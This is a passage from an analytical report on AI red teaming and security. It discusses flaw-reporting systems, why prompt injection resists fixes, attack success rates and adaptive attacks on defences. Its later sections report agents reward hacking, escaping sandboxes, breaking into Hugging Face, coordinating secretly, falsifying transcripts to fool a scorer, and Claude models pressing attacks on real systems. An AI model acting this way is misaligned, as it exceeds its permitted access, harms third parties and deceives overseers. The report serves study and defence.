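The 2024 exercise, which was meant to test this procedure, tested the panel only weakly. Staff from the Allen Institute and its partner in OLMo's safety programme, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports. Volunteers helped participants argue their case, but McGregor and colleagues do not describe an independent body that could overrule the judges. Conditions were also unusually favourable, with a help desk in the room and a developer that wanted people to find fault with its model. A company that received a damaging report shortly before a product launch might behave differently.

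### What developers accept

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Their paper appeared in 2026. Six of the systems show the range:

| Where to report | What it accepts | Whose systems | Anonymous reports | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through the bounty platform HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Anthropic's | Yes | 5 |
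| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | Google's | No | 8–9 |
| OpenAI, through the bounty platform Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | OpenAI's | No | 4 |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | OpenAI's | No | 6–9 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | Any | Yes | 13 |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Any | Yes | 7 |

None of the four developer channels lists hazards, the category for conditions that could cause harm but haven't yet. Shea-Blymyer's report would have been hard to file with any of these three companies. The invented laws he reported were not a vulnerability in the security sense, because no attacker was involved, or an incident, because no one had relied on them in court. Public databases would accept such a report, but the people who run them can't change the model.

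The limits within each programme can be just as important. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three in its vulnerability programme. It sends reports about forbidden content elsewhere. Microsoft's programme, as Cattell and colleagues described it in 2024, excluded prompt injections unless they reached another user's private information. These rules are reasonable for a security team with a budget, but they let a company truthfully advertise a bounty for its AI products that pays nothing for most of what this report has called AI red teaming.

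People who report flaws also face practical difficulties. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Someone whose jailbreak works on five companies' models has to fill in five different forms, and there is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for whether the reporter used it through a website, an API or another company's product, although developers said they needed to know this. Longpre and colleagues conclude that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" flaw reporting for software.

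Their remedy, FLARE-AI, is a single form that can send one report to many recipients. Following an earlier paper that Longpre led in 2025, it accepts every kind of flaw, whether or not an attacker is involved. The form sorts reports by asking whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the person answers yes to the last question, the form stops and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this.

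Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had found, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the 49 experts consulted. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Using the form also doesn't oblige a company to take responsibility for a flaw.

### Models whose uses nobody can list

People use the same language model to write poems, debug programs, plan funerals and understand their blood tests. No developer could list every use, and permitting only the listed ones would make the product much less valuable. If critics demand a complete specification, they are asking for something a general-purpose model can't have.

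Khlaaf proposes assessing one intended use at a time. That helps a law firm decide whether to buy a model, but the developer still has a product that people will use in thousands of ways before anyone has assessed those uses.

Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose becomes part of the model card, even if the developer never mentioned it. If the threshold were 1% of users and 2% were asking for legal advice, laws invented by the model would become reportable flaws. Without the clause, a developer could avoid reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues point to the French company Mistral, whose card for a basic model was too sparse for their procedure. They propose reviewing uses every three or six months and eventually keeping a shared public list of them.

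They don't say how common a use must be to meet the threshold, and that would be hard to set. The developer usually holds the data on how people use a hosted model, and nobody has such data for a model that people download and run themselves. A threshold would also miss rare uses that can be the most dangerous, such as getting help with a biological weapon, which very few people will ever ask for. But a card can cover that use with a restriction. A tester can check the claim "The model refuses to help with biological weapons" without a list of legitimate uses.

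A workable specification would therefore be incomplete. It would list the model's main uses, how well it should perform in them, and what it should never do. Testers and developers would still argue about the large area in between. McGregor and colleagues also think the best solution is probably a mixture of allowlist and denylist.

Someone has to judge the flaw reports about each use on the list. The DEF CON judges consulted legal experts about legal claims and had to work out whether a chemical formula described something dangerous. After struggling with answers in Japanese and Korean, they accepted only reports in English, which excluded the jailbreak that had earned Shea-Blymyer his first payment. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer who isn't prepared to judge flaw reports about a use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. Few companies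 that sell general-purpose models would want to apply that rule to medicine, law and every language their customers speak.

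## The reply that generative models cannot be patched or tested like software

Developers can answer critics such as McGraw that engineers designed the older methods for a different kind of product. Defenders of a separate approach point out that a language model has no complete specification, doesn't separate instructions from data, and can answer the same question differently each time. They add that nobody can trace its failures to a line of code and that retraining it doesn't eliminate a whole class of attack.

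Sinha and colleagues describe a camp that concludes from such differences that AI and software differ in kind, so AI needs its own disclosure centres and bounty programmes. This camp argues that treating AI red teaming as a branch of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure during a period of rapid change. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities don't differ in kind even if the systems do, because attackers don't care whether the weak point is a model or ordinary software. That is a good reason for one team to test both, but it doesn't show that the same repairs work on both. Sinha and colleagues themselves list AI weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix.

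### Instructions and data in one stream

People often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, one of the best-known weaknesses of websites. Programs use the language SQL to give commands to databases. If a shop's website pastes the name a customer types into a command that looks up that customer, an attacker can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name. The database receives a single piece of text and carries out the fragment as part of the command, which may give the attacker the whole customer list.

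Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the customer's name separately. Whatever the customer typed, the database never runs it as a command.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. David C, one of its technical directors, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no equivalent of the blank that keeps data separate from instructions in a SQL query. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts the next token. Developers can mark the email as data and train the model to give marked text less authority. But the model processes the marks like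 any other text, so nothing guarantees that it will respect them. He thinks it's very possible that developers will never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US agency NIST that tests AI systems for security risks, agrees with David C about the cause of the problem. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* calls the hijacking of AI agents "the latest incarnation of an age-old computer security problem", and CAISI's staff write that current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and outside data in one input. David C also traces SQL injection and buffer overflows to the confusion of data with instructions. He disagrees with people who expect the fix for those older flaws to work for generative models.

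So the mistake is familiar, but having no way to enforce the separation inside the component that makes the mistake is a new kind of problem. This applies to language models as developers build them now, and doesn't rule out a future design with two separate channels.

David C suggests that security people think of a model as a "confused deputy" instead. This is an established term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges on their behalf. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for one.

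The security method that still applies is to limit what a manipulated model can do. David C recommends ordinary software controls that restrict the system's actions, and quotes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, an email assistant that has just read a stranger's message could do only what the company would let a stranger do. It couldn't open the shared files, so a hidden instruction couldn't make it send them out. It also couldn't use those files to answer a customer's ordinary question, which may be the job it was bought to do.

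Microsoft has tried a less drastic version. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, the company's FIDES system uses information flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. The rules are deterministic, so they don't depend on the model detecting a problem.

David C also wants companies to log what the model reads, writes and does. Attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and their failed attempts to use the system's tools could give them away. Those attempts give security staff something to detect, which Khlaaf found missing from AI red teaming.

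He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. His account of SQL injection also partly supports critics who accuse AI developers of ignoring old lessons. Security specialists first described SQL injection in the 1990s, yet such attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become core to many websites and few of their developers had dealt with the risk. He fears a similar wave of break-ins as companies add language models to most of their applications.

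### Tests that produce a rate

A language model calculates how likely each possible next token is, and the software around it usually picks one partly at random. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal one time and a forbidden answer the next. Microsoft (2024), announcing a framework for automating AI red teaming, added that small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the output. Its red team had learned that generative systems need a testing strategy that accounts for probability. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president, told VentureBeat that models which don't give the same answer every time introduce "unprecedented risks".

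CAISI staff tried to make an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five harmful tasks, such as sending a stranger the user's login code. On a single attempt, the attacks worked 57% of the time on average. When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

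$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Anthropic reported that adaptive attackers succeeded 1% of the time, which PYMNTS describes as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a chance of $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of getting through at least once. Making 100 attempts can take as little effort as sending 100 emails.

The same formula shows that a test with no successful attacks proves little. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, and at a rate of 1% an attacker with 100 attempts would still probably succeed. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

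This applies to a result that attracted attention in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the model will meet on the web, attackers could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of cases. The evidence may be stronger than that figure suggests, because professional red-teamers attacked the preceding model, Opus 4.8, in 129 web environments when Anthropic tested it, according to VentureBeat. A persistent professional's failure in a scenario is stronger evidence of security than one failed prompt. But the scenarios weren't drawn at random from the web, and criminals will look for pages that Anthropic didn't think of.

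Real attempts aren't independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks after one, ten and a hundred attempts. VentureBeat gives similar figures for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without added safeguards. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The last column below shows the rate the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

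| Model | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula overestimates the attackers' success every time, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that attackers who make 100 attempts per scenario will succeed at least once in 63% of scenarios. They would actually succeed in about 43%. But a company whose product is in the vulnerable half faces a higher risk than the formula predicts, about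 87%.

An attack success rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that in a graphical one, attackers succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. A customer who read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of a product that uses a graphical interface.

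Security work already involved unpredictable results before generative models, though to a lesser degree. Some ordinary software bugs appear only when two operations happen to finish in the wrong order, so a tester may run the program many times before seeing one. Password guessing also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Locking an account after a few wrong guesses keeps the risk low even though any one guess could be right, and the same defence works for generative models. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and the company blocks the attacker after five attempts, the attacker has about a 5% chance of getting through. Testers have to change more than defenders do, because they need to repeat each attack and report its success rate along with the number of attempts, the setting and the safeguards.

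### The 2026 competition

The security company Gray Swan applied this kind of testing to 13 leading models in a public competition. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and CAISI helped plan the analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts in three weeks, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

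The participants tried to hijack agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and gave the user no sign of it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Participants kept finding successful attacks on each model at a roughly steady pace.

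These models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced most of them. The competition's design will stay relevant longer because it had a threat model in the security sense. The attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page, could read the conversation up to that point, and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. The agent then had one turn to act. Critics have complained that jailbreak papers leave out these details.

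Real attackers seldom know as much, but Dziemian and colleagues overstate the point when they call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. The rates are averages that include beginners' attempts and failed experiments, and a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. The rates also leave out most cases in which the agent took the harmful action but didn't hide it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official failure rate. A skilled attacker who didn't mind if the victim noticed could do considerably better than the published averages.

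Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, so some of them were reporting on their own companies' products. The organisers reduced the scope for bias by giving each participant a random set of false names for the models.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such comparisons can help users choose a model. McGraw's institute rejected a similar idea when it denied that there could be a security meter for AI. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of how secure a model would be in real use. The differences between models are still large enough to matter to a buyer.

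### Failures without a line of code

When a tester finds a buffer overflow, a programmer can usually find the line that failed to check the length. Sinha and colleagues note that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a misconfigured access control. Training a model, by contrast, adjusts billions of numbers together, and no single number contains the rule the model broke. A failure may come from a few pieces of training data whose effect shows up only much later, in circumstances nobody thought to test.

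People can generally read the source code of traditional software, but Sinha and colleagues mention exceptions, such as closed-source services and programs available only as compiled binaries. In those cases, a security tester has to send inputs, observe the outputs, and infer what produced them. Testing a language model from the outside is therefore a harder version of a problem security testers already face.

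Being unable to see how the system works is a new kind of problem for the developers who have to repair it. A software company can read its source code even when a tester can't. An AI developer has all of a model's parameters but can't read them as it would source code, although researchers have made some progress in interpreting what happens inside models.

The competition is an example of looking for a cause from the outside. Dziemian and colleagues retried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Some failed even against the model they had originally beaten, as one would expect of systems that answer differently from run to run. There was also a pattern across models. The 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model, while attacks that had beaten the Chinese model Qwen3 VL never worked against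 Opus 4.5. Very similar versions of one attack succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues think this points to a shared weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable guess, but the data don't show where the weakness is. The researchers acknowledge that participants could have noticed what worked on one model and adapted it for others, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. With ordinary software, someone could confirm a shared weakness by finding the same faulty code in nine products.

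Repairs to a model are hard to check when no one knows what caused the failure. A developer who retrains a model can only test the repair by attacking it again, whereas a programmer who adds a length check can read the new code and see why the attack no longer works. Developers can still test a model from the outside and rerun old attacks on every new version. They can also review the design of the ordinary software around the model, which people can still read. This review is worthwhile because, according to an older principle of dependable computing that Sinha and colleagues cite, engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they put the right controls around them.

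### What retraining and filters achieve

Many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection looked nearly perfect when their inventors tested them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-examined 12 of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some added protective instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some used a separate filter, and the rest relied on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker.

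The defences' inventors had mostly tested them against fixed collections of old attacks, or automated methods not designed for their particular defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their approach until something works. They tried automated searches, attacking models that learned from their successes, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They got past most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. One defence based on training had let through 2% of attacks on a standard benchmark, and an adaptive search raised this to 96% in the same setting. The most resistant of the four filters they tested failed 71% of the time.

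CAISI had found the same effect on a commercial model. The new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better than its predecessor at resisting older hijacking attacks, the strongest of which worked only 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK institute then developed attacks for this particular model, and the best one worked 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used while developing it.

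Nasr and colleagues attribute their results to a failure to apply security methods. Researchers in computer security and cryptography assume that an attacker knows how a defence works and has plenty of computing power, and researchers who studied altered images had learned to test this way too. According to Nasr and colleagues, most people who design defences for language models don't, which leaves the field worse off in this respect than research on altered images was a decade earlier. So the paper supports the critics' charge of neglect at least as much as the claim that models can't be made safe by familiar means. It also found that people were still better than automated search at breaking defences. On a selected set of problems, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively solved them all. People may have since lost this advantage, because OpenAI's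 GPT-Red did far better than human testers in the company's own comparison in 2026.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could fail, so they gave their attackers large resources and chose not to measure how difficult the attacks were. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Cattell aims instead to make each break "expensive and short lived", and a defence could meet that standard even if a well-equipped research team can break it. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

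Retraining has also improved since then. In the figures that Schneier quotes, the chance of an attacker beating Claude within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Nasr and colleagues had noted that, for altered images, only training in which the attacks adapt as the model learns produced meaningful resistance. OpenAI uses this kind of training with GPT-Red. But progress is uneven. In Anthropic's comparison, attackers beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, barely below GPT-5.5's 20.8%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers might never fully solve prompt injection.

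Retraining therefore makes attacks rarer, and the improvement can be large, but no published result shows that it has removed the whole class.

### Spectre and internet routing

Security professionals have had to manage flaws like this before. Sinha and colleagues give two examples: Spectre, a weakness in processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet.

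*Spectre Attacks* (2018) describes how a fast processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them in advance. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded steps still leave traces, for instance in the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker's program can time how long it takes to fetch various items, work out which ones are in the cache, and use that to reconstruct secrets it isn't allowed to read. Designers had assumed that the discarded steps had no consequences for security.

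The Google team responsible for running web pages' code in Chrome tried to fix Spectre in software. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) concluded that the vulnerabilities were fundamental design flaws, not bugs, and that experts had overlooked them for decades. They knew of no comprehensive software fix. MIT Technology Review wrote that a processor can't distinguish a good command from a malicious one, even in principle. David C writes something very similar about language models.

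Chrome had relied partly on the rules of the programming language to stop one page's code from reading another's data in the same memory. In response to the processor flaw, Mcilroy and colleagues at Google assumed that hostile code could read everything in the memory it shared, so they moved the browser towards running pages in separate processes, which the operating system keeps apart. The flaw remained, but there was less for an attacker to steal. The same reasoning underlies the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

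Isolation didn't end the problem. Six years after the discovery of Spectre, TechSpot reported that two researchers in Zurich had bypassed barriers Intel and AMD had added to their processors, and the manufacturers had to issue updates again. Manufacturers still patch against particular attacks as they appear, although they know others will follow.

Security people are thus familiar with flaws that nobody can patch, but prompt injection is much easier to exploit than Spectre and can do more damage. In a Spectre attack, the attacker has to run carefully written code on the victim's machine, whereas a person with no technical training can write a prompt injection in an email. Spectre leaks data, while a hijacked agent can send messages, spend money or delete files.

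Sinha and colleagues propose handling such flaws with a distinction that security catalogues already make. CVE numbers identify particular vulnerabilities, and a companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes their general types. A model's tendency to follow instructions in outside text would be a type, which nobody can fix for now. If one company's assistant sends customer files to strangers, that would be a particular vulnerability, which the company could fix the same day by removing a permission. The distinction also affects disclosure. Ninety days of secrecy gives a company time to write a patch, but when no patch is possible, Sinha and colleagues expect that disclosure may take longer and require coordination with more of the people affected, especially when the model's weights are public.

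The Border Gateway Protocol is an example of an insecure design that became too widespread to replace. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the protocol itself can't check whether this is true. A network that makes a false announcement, by mistake or on purpose, can draw in traffic meant for another network. Engineers have added checks, but they can't start again because every network depends on the protocol to reach the others.

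Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI was not yet locked into insecure designs in this way and that developers still had a rare chance to standardise on safer ones. By that December, David C was describing a path towards putting generative AI into most applications. A company can easily decide before installing an email assistant that the assistant will never send mail on its own, but that decision becomes much harder once staff and customers expect replies at night.

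## The reply that the harm can come from the model itself

A prompt injection requires an attacker to write the hidden instruction. Many AI safety researchers also worry about harm without an attacker. For example, a company's email assistant might send out the customer list because doing so helps with a task an employee gave it.

These researchers argue that security methods assume an adversary outside the system and a system that does nothing on its own. An AI agent chooses its own steps, and it may take some that neither its developer nor its user intended. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become part of cybersecurity, but concede that this possibility "differs substantially" from existing threat models, because the software itself becomes the adversary. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap similarly classifies preventing the theft or sabotage of models as security, and making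 sure that models don't cause harm autonomously as alignment.

### How ordinary training can produce misalignment

A model is misaligned when it works towards something its developers didn't intend. This requires no malice and often has an ordinary cause. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completed tasks, so if a shortcut earns the reward, training makes the agent more likely to take it. Researchers call this reward hacking, a form of the specification gaming that DeepMind's team described.

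In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI gives an example from its own training. An agent had to save a post on a practice social media site so that the post's "updated" time showed a particular second in April 2025. The site had no button for setting the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during one training run. Developers can't penalise every shortcut, because people often want an agent to find a better way to do a job.

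### Red teaming without an attacker

Testers can look for misalignment by putting a model in a situation where misbehaving would help it complete its task, to see whether it does. The 2023 executive order's definition of AI red teaming covered such tests, because it included looking for unforeseen or undesirable behaviour. But Sven Cattell's objection applies fully to them, because the tester plays an employer or a customer and no one is attacking anything. Calling this red teaming makes sense only if the model is the suspected adversary, and even then the tester is giving the model a chance to misbehave rather than imitating an enemy.

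Developers also run a related test that is much closer to what security researchers mean by red teaming. They tell a model to break out of its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it, so the model plays the attacker and the target is the developer's own defences. Anthropic does this with models it hasn't released yet.

The two tests measure different things, because a model that can escape when told to may never try it unprompted, and a model may also try repeatedly without the skill to succeed.

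### Insiders and hostile programs

Security people have never assumed that everyone inside an organisation is trustworthy. They call the danger from people with legitimate access the insider threat. A bank can limit the harm a clerk might do without knowing whether he is greedy, careless or being blackmailed. It lets him open only the accounts he works on, requires a colleague to approve large transfers, keeps the payment system on a separate network, and records what he does. Sinha and colleagues mention the parallel between misaligned AI and insiders but don't develop it.

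Much of this also applies to AI agents. A defence that limits what a component can do works regardless of why the component misbehaves. The email assistant's threat model did not include the assistant among its four adversaries, but the approval button would also stop the assistant from sending out the customer list on its own initiative.

Malware analysts are an even closer comparison, because they deliberately run hostile programs to study them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises developers to isolate models under test the way analysts isolate malware, with no access to working passwords or the open internet. It warns that blocking ordinary web traffic can leave other channels open. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends narrow, short-lived credentials and says companies should monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions, since each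 step may look harmless by itself.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to exploit a given weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. The agents ran in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from each other. But they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

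On 8 July, agents began using a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they improvised inside the shared service. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board.

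The two reports differ on the motive for the attack. OpenAI writes that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face.

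Faulty tasks contributed too. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

METR's evidence has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review and relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any removals important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also didn't examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident. OpenAI's own account is the main source on that, and it is more credible because much of it is embarrassing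 to the company.

### Claude and the open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Claude didn't need to escape from the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running it, had left it connected to the internet. Claude's prompt incorrectly described the environment as having no internet access. In one scenario, the made-up target company shared its name with a real website.

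The three models involved behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and continued the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. One of its grounds was that the computers gave the year as 2026.
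- An unreleased model concluded that its target had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

The last model was also the newest, which is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic's diagnosis changed within a month. In July it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, the harness being the software that runs a model as an agent. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models may have interpreted evidence to preserve their belief that their surroundings were simulated, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

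The August post also covers an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistaken connection can't explain those actions.

### Where the comparison with an insider strains

A bank hires clerks one at a time, and their characters differ, but "1,200 agents" really means one model run 1,200 times, as Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* points out. That slightly oversimplifies OpenAI's tests, which used more than one model, but it shows why rare behaviour matters. The six runs Anthropic found amount to about 1 in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a developer making 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one such incident. The actual runs weren't independent, since four of the six took place in the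 same scenario, with the same trap each time.

Using copies of the same model also weakens the rule that a second person must approve a payment. If 1% of clerks are dishonest, independently of one another, the chance that both clerks handling a payment are dishonest is about 0.01%. Two copies of a model may share the same fault, in which case the second adds much less protection. Machine reviewers can still be useful. In preliminary tests on records of the July attack, OpenAI's "auto-review" system, in which another model checks an agent's riskier actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

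Agents can also work faster than people. Rapid7, a security company, writes that many procedures for detecting attacks assume a pause between stages. This is a reasonable worry about future attacks, but speed doesn't explain what happened in July. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted several days, and OpenAI's first warnings came in May.

Testing is less reliable if the subject's behaviour depends on what it believes about the test. People behave better when they think someone is watching, and the agents in July made some effort to manage how they looked to the scorer. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI found little sign that they had also tried to deceive human reviewers. Anthropic's incidents show a different problem. Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what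 it would do if it were sure its surroundings were real.

The threat of dismissal or prison deters most bank clerks from stealing, but nobody can threaten a model in the same way, although further training can change how it behaves. The agents did expect to fail their task as a penalty for cheating, but this mostly led them to look for ways to hide the evidence. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others, and banks rarely have to plan for that kind of self-sacrifice.

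Unlike employers, developers can often read a model's written reasoning, rerun the same situation with one detail changed, and shut down every copy they control. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs after the incident. Its records had contained evidence of the tendency for months, but the company hadn't been looking for this kind of behaviour across all its research.

### A failure of ordinary isolation

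Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks talk of rogue machines is a distraction. In an interview that the AI Now Institute quotes, she blames OpenAI for sidelining "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. She adds that OpenAI benefits from attributing autonomy or intent to its models, because this excuses the company and makes its products look powerful.

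OpenAI's own chronology supports much of this:

- 26 May: Agents in a training run reached the internet through the shared service. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board activity and some of the forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
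- 5 July: After the shared service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed the holes they knew about.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The agents found another way out the next day.
- 19 July: A new alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents with Hugging Face, which had already announced the break-in on 16 July.

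The agents therefore had internet access for 11 days before the alert that led to their discovery. The incident was an unplanned test of OpenAI's detection and response, the kind of test Khlaaf had said was missing from AI red teaming.

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, criticised the design. He told The Stack that the agents had no need to use the shared service directly. They could have asked people, or other agents outside the sandbox, to put the packages in a place they could only read from. He added that high-security tests normally put the sandbox behind a data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. His arrangement would have slowed down tests involving tens of thousands of agents, but it would have removed the route the agents used. Keirstead also suspected that nobody was monitoring the environment. OpenAI's later report shows that alarms had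 gone off and the tests had continued anyway.

Named security practitioners have published little other detailed criticism, and most of it is in short comments to the press. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American that the agent had not really run amok. Daniel Alabi, an electrical and computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on an assessment made at the start of the test. Ramesh (2026) reports in *When the sandbox won't hold* that Alabi wants developers to reassess a long-running task whenever the agent gains a new ability. That is good advice given what happened in July, when agents kept acquiring new passwords and privileges.

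Anthropic's three incidents fit this reading even better. Claude used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, and a properly closed network would have prevented all three.

### An actor missing from the threat model

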